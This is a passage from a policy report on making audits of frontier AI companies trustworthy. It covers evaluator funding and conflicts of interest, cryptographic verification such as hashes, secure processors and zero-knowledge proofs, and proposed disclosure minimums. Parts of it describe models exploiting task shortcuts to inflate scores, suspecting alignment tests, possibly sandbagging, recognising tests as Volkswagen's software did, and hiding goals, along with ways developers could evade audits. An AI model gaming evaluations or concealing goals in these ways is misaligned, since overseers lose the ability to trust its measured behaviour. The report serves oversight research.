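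Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The researchers thought the changes supported one another. For example, auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked them, and even with checks, plants could look for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

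According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. All four researchers work with J-PAL, a research centre.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

AI companies choose which evaluators to admit and whether to invite them back, although these evaluators don't work like the Gujarat auditors, who sold plants cheap reports with the results the plants wanted. The main evaluators differ in how they handle money.

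METR is funded by donations. It gets free use of AI companies' models but takes no money from the companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Before this ban on employees' donations, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said in an undated Effective Altruism Forum post that METR was open to them within limits, for example if they made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

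Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the organization received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce's rules allow it to charge for evaluations, but as of November 2026 it had never done so. Transluce also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a company, directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that company's systems.

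Readers of Transluce's coming report on OpenAI may want to know that nearly a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from people who worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Transluce's donors have tried to influence its work, and Transluce's policy is to refuse any funding that comes with editorial control. But this kind of conflict would bias a report against the company being evaluated, rather than in its favor as usual, and a reader who knew only that OpenAI paid no fee would miss it.

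Apollo Research usually charges the organisations it evaluates. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should receive a fair market price until the field has a better arrangement. Apollo does not accept payment that depends on the outcome, or other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

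A ban on payment by results addresses the crudest problem in Gujarat, where a plant could refuse to pay for an unwelcome report. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the next contract. METR's approach removes the fee as well, but METR still depends on companies for access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. An organisation that studies unreleased models can achieve financial independence much more easily than operational independence, because only the developer can provide those models.

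METR's statement that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold is good evidence that METR's wish for future access doesn't control what it writes, but it can't show that the wish has no effect. Even under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported about 16% of readings as over the limit, when the true share was roughly three times as high.

### Staff, friends and shared donors

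An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest even if the evaluator itself has no financial conflicts. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, lists minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist of possible conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not former jobs, past consulting or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

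One of his examples comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks separately, which the checklist did not require. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't address how the prospect of future access might influence an evaluation. It also allows a company to have financial control over an organisation that evaluates its competitor, though the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake. He notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the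 panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traces how the same wealthy donors have invested in AI companies and funded charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies, a charity and an environmental inspector had the same connections. He doubts that the field passes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

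This is a fair point about public trust, but weaker evidence about accuracy. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator changed or suppressed because of these ties. In a new field, many people who understand frontier models will have worked for a company that builds them. Excluding them all would reduce conflicts of interest, but would probably also reduce d. A cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for moves in both directions, would be more moderate. It would not cover friendships, and would make recruitment harder for organisations that already struggle to match AI companies' pay.

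Krywko reports Chiodo's concern that embedded evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators can't easily disclose this influence because they may not notice it.

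### Could anyone assign AI evaluators at random?

One objection to copying the Gujarat experiment is that AI has too few qualified evaluators. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all taking standard measurements during short visits, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. A random draw might send specialists in biological weapons to examine how a company monitors its coding agents. Each new team would also have to pass the company's security checks and learn how its systems work, which could take up much of a short audit.

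This is a strong objection to a simple lottery, but there are other ways to take the choice away from the company. An outside body could match evaluators to companies by expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. It could plausibly assign evaluators too. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the expertise an audit needs, and that the field urgently explore ways to make evaluators depend less on payment from the companies they examine.

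Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments longer than a year might suit settings such as financial auditing, where a new auditor has to learn the client's books. A company that could neither end an evaluator's term early nor extend it would have much less influence over the report. But a longer term gives evaluators more time to become part of the company, so a fixed limit, like Gujarat's three years, would be a reasonable compromise.

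Random rechecks need fewer people than random assignment. A second team could re-examine a random sample of the transcripts or records behind a report. This should work well for factual questions, such as whether a monitoring system was running on a given day. It would work less well for an overall judgement about risk, because two competent teams may disagree and there is no agreed method for settling the disagreement. For the same reason, nobody could yet fairly pay AI evaluators a bonus for the accuracy of such judgements. Duflo and colleagues also thought that rechecks alone would be a weak incentive while companies could still choose a lenient auditor.

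Another reply is that evaluators in a small field may police themselves, because each has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues agreed that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but added that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The field may also grow. When Gujarat's new system offered auditors better terms, more volunteered than it needed. But those auditors already had the skills, and it takes much longer to train someone to investigate a frontier model.

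Companies could also admit several evaluators at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks, and let them say where they disagree. Suppose two evaluators investigate independently, each with an 80% chance of finding a serious problem if there is one. If both can publish freely and both reports are clean, the chance of a problem falls from the original 20% to about 1%, compared with 5% after one clean report. But if the company controls what both can publish, and half the time removes the problem from every report that mentions it, two clean reports leave the chance at 11.5%, only slightly below the 13% after one.

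## Can outsiders verify a claim without seeing the evidence?

Outsiders can check some claims no matter who controls the report. The claim has to be narrow and factual, such as that a model with certain weights scored 62% on a certain test, or that a company trained a model on the data it listed. Four methods could help: hashes that a company publishes in advance, secure processors that run a test and sign the result, zero-knowledge proofs, and replays of parts of a training run. A hash takes almost no computing, while a zero-knowledge proof can take dozens of times as much as producing the answer it covers.

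### Publishing a hash in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and any change to the file produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

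Suppose a developer publishes such a hash in March and lets an evaluator examine the model in June. The evaluator hashes its file and compares the two strings. If they match, it has the model that the developer hashed in March. Outsiders get only the published string and the evaluator's word that it matched, but a regulator who obtains the file later can repeat the comparison. An evaluator can also hash its test questions to show that it didn't change them after seeing the results, or hash a full report before the company redacts it.

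Short texts need extra protection when hashed. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist in 2025. Anthropic could have published hashes of the answers, but if an answer was "yes" or "no", anyone could have hashed both words and seen which matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the number only to people who may see the answer.

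A company can also use a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of many records into one. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. If it later reveals one record out of 1,000 along with about ten of the intermediate hashes, anyone can confirm that the record belonged to the original set without seeing the others.

A hash can't show that a record is true or that a set of records is complete. If the developer edited a transcript before hashing it, the edited version will match the hash. A developer could also hash several versions of a dataset and later reveal whichever one suits it, unless it said publicly at the start what each hash covered.

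### How many records should an evaluator open?

Someone has to open the transcripts and compare them with another source, such as server logs, to find any that the developer altered before sealing them with a hash. Checking every transcript may take too long, so the evaluator can check a random sample.

Suppose a developer has altered 10 of 1,000 sealed transcripts and the evaluator draws 100 at random. The chance that the first one is genuine is 990/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 989/999, and so on. Multiplying these 100 fractions gives about a 35% chance that every transcript drawn is genuine, so the evaluator catches at least one altered transcript about 65% of the time. To catch at least one 95% of the time, it would need to draw about 260.

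In general, if k of N records are false and the evaluator draws n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula assumes that the evaluator recognises any false record it sees, but the evaluator may miss one if the developer also altered the server logs.

The chance that random sampling finds a false record depends much more on the share of records that are false than on the size of the archive. If 1% are false, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the archive holds ten thousand records or ten million. But if the developer altered one carefully chosen transcript out of 1,000, the evaluator would have to open 950 to have the same chance of finding it.

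The developer also must not know in advance which records the evaluator will draw. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to audit training runs in which a public service releases new random numbers on a fixed schedule, and the audit uses the first release after the developer has sealed its records. Outsiders could then work out for themselves which records the evaluator had to open. The prototype generated its own random numbers instead, so an outsider would have to trust whoever ran it.

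### Running a test on a secure processor

An evaluator can hash a model only if it receives the model file. Most evaluators work through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could publish the hash of one model and use a different one in the evaluation.

The developer can also record the questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but an evaluator can't easily confirm this. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, writes that the cybersecurity company Dragos reported privacy failures at several AI model providers in November 2026. Some of the failures affected requests that were supposed to leave no data behind. OpenRouter, which passes requests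 to such providers, then removed 125 connections from its no-retention list.

A secure processor can protect both sides. It runs a program in an encrypted area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. It can also sign a statement of which program it ran, using a secret key that stays inside the chip. In *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), the audit works as follows:

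1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The processor starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. It signs a statement that the key belongs to a secure processor running that software.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement, then use the key to encrypt the model and the test before they send them in. Neither can read what the other has sent.
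4. The processor runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

An outsider receives the result, the hashes and the signature, but not the weights or the questions. A valid signature shows that the model and test with those hashes produced that result. After the audit, another secure processor loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's, and signs each reply to a user. Customers can then confirm that they are getting the model the evaluator tested.

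The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's cloud on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs (graphics processors) normally used for large models. It produced about two tokens (word fragments) per second at $5.80 per 100,000, while a GPU produced 202 per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Using ordinary processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and the secure mode roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues thought that GPUs with built-in security could reduce the total overhead to about five times, but in 2025 that technology could not yet spread one model over several GPUs, as the largest models require.

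Compression also affected the results. The compressed model in the prototype answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a GPU. Other differences in the set-up explain part of this gap. The protocol can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the original, but someone still has to judge whether the compressed model's results apply to the original.

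Outsiders must also trust the company that makes the secure processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this approach ties an audit to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. Developers could run the same audit on several manufacturers' processors and let readers choose which signature to trust, but then a flaw in any one processor could leak the model and the questions.

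This method works best for tests that the parties can fully specify in advance. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes many techniques for examining a model's internals, including some in which the evaluator changes internal values and watches how the output changes. An evaluator using these techniques would often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one, which isn't possible with a processor that runs a fixed program and returns a single score.

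### Proving what a model produced

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders don't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a value that works much like a hash. When the model answers a prompt, the company uses the weights and a record of the calculation to create a proof, a file that anyone can check with a verifying program. An outsider receives the prompt, the reply, the commitment and the proof. If the proof is valid, the committed model gives that reply to that prompt, and the outsider learns nothing else about the weights.

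In 2024 a leading system, zkLLM, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one high-end GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The company needs 39 minutes to create the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

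To prove a test score, a company would need a proof for every answer. At FlashProve's reported speed, one GPU would take about two and a half hours to generate proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each, and an outsider would need almost five hours to check them. That is practical for an important safety test. But outsiders would have to see the questions to check the proofs and mark the answers. If the questions were secret, the company would need a more complicated proof that also covered the marking.

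The company would also see the questions, because it runs the model and creates the proofs. Bucknall and colleagues criticise two earlier zero-knowledge audit proposals for assuming that the developer can see the whole audit. A secure processor protects an evaluator's test better, but it requires trusting the processor's manufacturer.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that by default a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token. This would suit a multiple-choice test in which the answer is a single letter. An optional setting covers every token of a longer reply, but less strictly. A reply that has been cut short still passes as complete, so in a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part.

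A harder problem is that the proof concerns a slightly different model from the one a company normally runs. Companies run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. According to Solberg, the most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of one model, it differed at almost 14%. Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the effect on a test score may be small. But an honest company could be unable to prove a particular reply that its ordinary model gave.

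For this reason, FlashProve-Next checks random parts of the calculation that the company actually ran and allows for rounding errors. This allowance is so large that, with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect far more than half. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073.

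*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes sampling further. The company hashes the whole record of a calculation, then reveals only a sampled path through it. This is extremely fast, but the company must also reveal the weights along that path.

| System | Model tested | Reported cost | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested | Yes |
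| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No; about 20,000 proofs could reveal them |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | Yes |
| Lightweight proofs | Compared with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | Under 6 milliseconds to hash the record; zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its proof | Not the sampled ones |

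Outsiders also have to trust the program that verifies the proof. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a slow reference verifier accepts only valid statements. The faster verifier gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them.

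### Replaying parts of the training

A proof that a model produced a particular reply doesn't show how the company trained the model. In its checklist, for example, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had trained its model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. An evaluator could investigate this by repeating part of the training and comparing the result with the company's records.

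ReplayAudit lets an auditor check the training when a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company hashes a record of each training step and regularly saves the complete state of the training. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the company has sealed all the records at the end. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, trains the model forward on the same data, and compares the outcome with the sealed record. Because this requires the model and the data, only a privileged-access evaluator could do the replay for a secret model. Outsiders would receive the hashes, the list of checked steps and the verdict.

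Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step training run on a model with 7 billion parameters. The auditor drew ten steps to check and found that the record for step 35 was false, because it showed no change to the model but replaying the step produced a change. The audit stopped there after about two and a half minutes, while the original training took six. Separate, targeted checks caught the other two faults.

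The researchers also tried checking steps with unusual records first. In tests on a smaller model, this cut the time needed by 49% or 67% when the fault was a wrong learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. When the company had skipped steps, this method took 38% longer than random sampling because those steps did not stand out. A company that knew the method could also make its false records look ordinary.

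Exact replay is difficult because computers round decimal numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these differences build up during training. ReplayAudit therefore fixes the order of the calculations. This and the record-keeping made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

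In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer, including a recent Mac, and get exactly the same result. They published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. No single computer could repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so they invite many people to check different steps.

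Training took about a month on 48 GPUs, roughly five times as long as it would have with standard software. The run used about 4 × 10^21 calculations, by a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token of training data. The threshold in California's SB 53 is about 25,000 times higher, so nobody has yet shown that exact replay is practical for the models that law covers.

A full check of OPEN-1B would show whether its developers used only the data they published. It could expose a backdoor they had added with undisclosed data, but it would not show that the published data are harmless. A partial check is much weaker. If only one of the run's 80,957 steps were false, people would have to check almost 77,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of training data can be enough to create a backdoor.

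A company that wants to keep its data secret would need a zero-knowledge proof of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. But according to Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* studies properties of the finished model, so it can't replace a check of the training steps.

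### What a valid proof can't settle

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software weakened the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to argue that evaluators may need to keep their methods secret. The case also shows why the choice of test matters to outsiders. A secure processor could have signed the emissions results, and the signature would have been valid because the cars really did produce them. An AI model that recognises a safety test could get a valid proof in the same way.

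A proof about the tested model also doesn't show that customers get that model. The company has to prove this separately, either by running the product on secure processors or by proving that replies to customers came from the tested model. Proving every reply would be far too expensive with FlashProve today, but proving a random one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 9% to the computing bill. If 1% of replies came from another model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company would have to save the replies before anyone drew the sample, and it would need a fair way to treat honest replies that fail the check because of rounding.

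Even then, the proof would cover only the model, not the safeguards around it. Anthropic could have proved that its audited model wrote every reply in the contractor exchanges that ran without bioweapon filters, but that proof would not have shown outsiders that the filters were missing.

The table shows how much each method helps with the four checks that an outsider would want to make.

| Method | Access | Reporting | Inference | Omission |
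|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Identifies the file that the evaluator examined | Exposes later changes to a record | No help | Exposes the removal of a sealed record, but not of one that nobody sealed |
| Secure processor | Identifies the model and the test | Confirms the score | No help | A public log makes it harder to hide a bad result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identifies the model that gave the answers | Confirms the answers, and also the score if it covers the marking | No help | Little help, because the company chooses what to prove |
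| Selective replay | Confirms that the evaluator had usable data and saved states | Exposes false records in the sample | No help | Can expose skipped steps or undisclosed data in the sample |

The secure processor's log may be incomplete, because Schnabl and colleagues did not design their system to withstand attacks that interrupt the service. A developer who expected a bad score might be able to cut the connection before the result reached the log. Announcing each test beforehand, as Transluce did with its pilot, would help here too.

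These methods could verify only parts of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could in principle prove the test scores of its unreleased models. It could also seal its records of computing power and let a second evaluator open a random sample. But METR's estimate of how much AI had contributed to the company's recent acceleration was a judgement. A company can prove that an evaluator saw certain numbers, but another expert has to read those numbers to find out whether the evaluator interpreted them well.

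## What is the least an audit report must disclose?

An audit report should disclose at least enough for a knowledgeable reader to show that its conclusion is wrong, if it is. English judges settled on a similar rule for control orders in *AF (No 3)*. But an AI evaluator's position differs from a special advocate's, in some ways that weaken the case for such a minimum and some that strengthen it.

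### How far the comparison with courts holds

An evaluator has no client, whereas a special advocate acts for one person, who has a lot to lose and may know facts that nobody else does. AF had a right to the gist because of what the state had done to him. Most readers of an audit report have no comparable grievance, so fairness to an individual is a much weaker argument for disclosure in these reports.

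The argument about mistakes still applies, because a wrong finding about a model can stand for years if the people who know better never hear the reasons for it. But the evaluator can't tell in advance who those people are. They might include a former contractor, a customer or a researcher at a rival company, so the gist has to go to everyone, including competitors and people who want to misuse the model. Publishing an audit makes its contents available to the whole world, which is what judges in control order cases assumed would happen to anything a suspect learned.

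The best reason for AI audit reports to include a gist of the evidence is probably that readers need it to challenge the conclusion. In court, the special advocate argues and the judge decides, whereas an AI evaluator gathers the evidence, weighs it and writes the conclusion. Usually nobody has the job of arguing the other side, so readers have to do it themselves, and they can't without knowing roughly what the evidence was.

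The rule in *AF (No 3)* worked because a minister who would not disclose enough lost the control order. Usually no judge can force that choice on a company that redacts an audit report. But an evaluator with editorial control can force a similar one by refusing to publish a claim as an audited finding unless the company allows the minimum disclosure. The evaluator needs to settle this before the work starts and have some protection if the company retaliates. In its September 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

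An AI company can also decline the audit altogether, which the minister could not do. Until laws like the one in Illinois make audits compulsory, it loses little by declining. A very demanding minimum might therefore reduce the number of audits instead of improving them. So the minimum should consist mostly of facts about the audit, which a company can reveal with little harm to itself, and include as few facts as possible about how the company builds its models.

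A model can also often take the same test again, whereas nobody can rerun a meeting between two terrorism suspects. If the model is publicly available and the claim concerns its answers, the evaluator can publish instructions for repeating the test so that outsiders can check the result themselves. They also need to know how precise the result was. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so an outsider who tries 100 similar questions and gets 78% has not refuted the original result. If both tests had used 1,000 questions, the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

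Repeating a test helps less with claims about past events, such as training, internal use or staff conduct. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not. When outsiders can't retest a claim, the gist must disclose more.

A detainee may be able to answer an allegation with an alibi, but an outsider can answer an audit report that found no problems only with a counterexample or by showing that the evaluator would probably have missed a problem if there were one. The gist of such a report therefore has to describe how the evaluator searched as carefully as what it found.

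### A proposed test

Lord Phillips held that a person under a control order must be told enough to give "effective instructions" to a special advocate. Outsiders have no advocate to instruct, but they can publish a reply, run an experiment or write to a regulator. The following test adapts his to them. It is this report's own proposal, and no court, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

An audit report discloses enough if it lets an informed outsider respond with a fact, a test or a rival explanation that could change the conclusion.

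An informed outsider knows the subject well but has seen none of the secret evidence. Such a person might still offer a fact, a test or a rival explanation of the evidence. A contractor might remember that a safety filter was off, or a researcher might run an experiment on the released model. METR offered a rival explanation when it argued that a model might hide a bad goal with almost no reasoning.

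A disclosure is sufficient if outsiders are able to respond to it, even if nobody does or every response turns out to be mistaken. The test applies to each claim separately, so one report can pass on some findings and fail on others. METR's criticism of Anthropic's employee survey passes, because METR quoted the wording and readers could look for flaws that METR had missed. The effective compute estimate in Anthropic's 2025 risk report fails, because readers learned only that a figure existed.

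Evaluators may apply the test badly to their own drafts, because people who have seen the evidence easily overlook what a reader lacks. To check, they could give the draft, with the company's redactions, to an expert who has seen nothing else and ask for a list of everything that might change the conclusion. The draft fails if the list contains only "I would need to see the data".

### Eight things to disclose

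The test leads to eight items. The first is the exact claim, since nobody can refute a vague one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. In its example, from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising the model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. An evaluator with such results can't claim to have found the limit of the model's ability, only that the model failed within 100 million tokens, which someone with more money could then test.

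The evaluator also has to state the model version and the dates of the work. "Version" should include the settings, tools, safeguards and surrounding software, because any of these can change the result. Dates are useful to people with inside knowledge. For example, a former employee who remembers that a monitoring system broke down in May needs to know whether the audit covered that month.

The third item is a list of what the evaluator saw, what it asked for and what the company refused. Transluce has promised all of this for its pilot at OpenAI. The list lets an outsider argue that the evaluator found nothing because it never saw the relevant records. Someone who has worked at the company might also notice a kind of record the evaluator never thought to request.

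Readers also need to know the evaluator's methods and how likely those methods were to find a problem. An evaluator can sometimes measure this by planting known problems and counting how many it catches. It should also explain how it checked for misleading results, because such checks can change a conclusion substantially. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

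In another of OpenAI's examples, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to retraining or stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Because Apollo reported both results, a reader can accept the scores and still argue that the model answered correctly because it suspected a test.

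Evaluators should also say what evidence would have reversed their conclusion. Outsiders may have such evidence and would then know that it matters. Readers could also see whether any evidence could have changed the conclusion. Ideally, evaluators write this down before seeing any results and publish a hash of it, so that they can't change it later unnoticed.

An audit report must also disclose dissent among the evaluators. According to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic supported its main conclusion, so the team was not unanimous. Readers would usually learn more from the minority's reasons than from its size, because its members have seen the secret evidence and still doubt the conclusion.

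An audit report needs to mark each redaction where it occurs, give the reason for it, and state whether it was material. METR's 2025 tests cover most of this, if evaluators judge materiality as broadly as METR did in practice. Setting an expiry date for commercial redactions would also be sensible, since a figure for the computing power behind a 2024 model is probably worth much less to competitors now than it was then.

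Finally, the evaluator should disclose who paid for the work and who could stop or edit the report. These facts rarely refute a finding, but they support another explanation for a clean report, that the evaluator found a problem and could not or did not want to publish it.

Most of these items describe the audit and not the model, so a company should seldom have a good reason to keep them secret.

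### What existing standards ask for

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, mainly covers the conditions under which they work. Bak-Coleman quotes clauses requiring that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 therefore helps most with the last item on the list, although its checklist has gaps, which Bak-Coleman criticises. For instance, one contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report assessed, and its AEF-1 checklist did not show this.

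According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its own conditions at OpenAI, so it will report against a standard from a body it leads. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a good reason for people outside the forum to help revise the standard.

In its September principles, Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report publicly on them. This fits the first item well, and it comes close to the fifth because anyone trying to falsify a claim has to decide what would count against it. Apollo describes the principles as "a minimal starting point", and they cover only the risk that models covertly work against their developers.

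*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes into much more detail about method. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU completed it in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring. If they adjust the prompts or the scoring as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. With that record, a reader could tell whether an evaluator tried 20 prompts and reported only the best.

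But the guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or test how a model tends to behave. OpenAI also left open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment. So embedded evaluators have the least guidance on these claims, the kind Apollo is now testing at OpenAI.

The Canadian note comes closest to a general list. It recommends disclosing the purpose of the evaluation, the methods, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It advises evaluators on what to keep secret but doesn't discuss developers removing passages from an evaluator's report. The table compares the note with OpenAI's playbook and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

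| Item | ISED, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum letter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Purpose and context of use | Yes | Findings only |
| Version and dates | Version and settings | Version, settings, tools and safeguards | No |
| Material seen, requested and refused | No | No | Nature of access, but not refusals |
| Methods and their power | Methods, uncertainty and limits | Methods, budget and validity checks | Methods |
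| Evidence that would have reversed the conclusion | No | No | No |
| Dissent | No | No | Yes |
| Redactions, with reasons and materiality | Describes how to summarise withheld material | No | Limits the permitted reasons and the time for redaction |
| Payment and publication rights | Conflicts of interest | No | Conflicts of interest and the wider terms |

None of the three addresses what would have reversed the conclusion. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, summarises related advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results would change the next step. INESIA offers this as a way to plan the work, but an evaluator who has followed the advice could also publish the answer with almost no extra work.

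### One finding in three versions

Suppose an evaluator spends three months inside a company and concludes that training did not reward deception. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), developers must be able to make four claims. The first, that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers, closely resembles the evaluator's conclusion.

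The shortest possible report gives only a conclusion, such as "We found no evidence that training rewarded Model M for deception." Outsiders have almost no way to check this claim. If a researcher catches the released model deceiving a user, the evaluator can reply that the model learned to deceive from text on the internet. A former employee who remembers a badly designed training task can't tell whether the evaluator looked at it. Readers also can't tell whether the evaluator read ten transcripts or ten thousand.

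A gist might read as follows:

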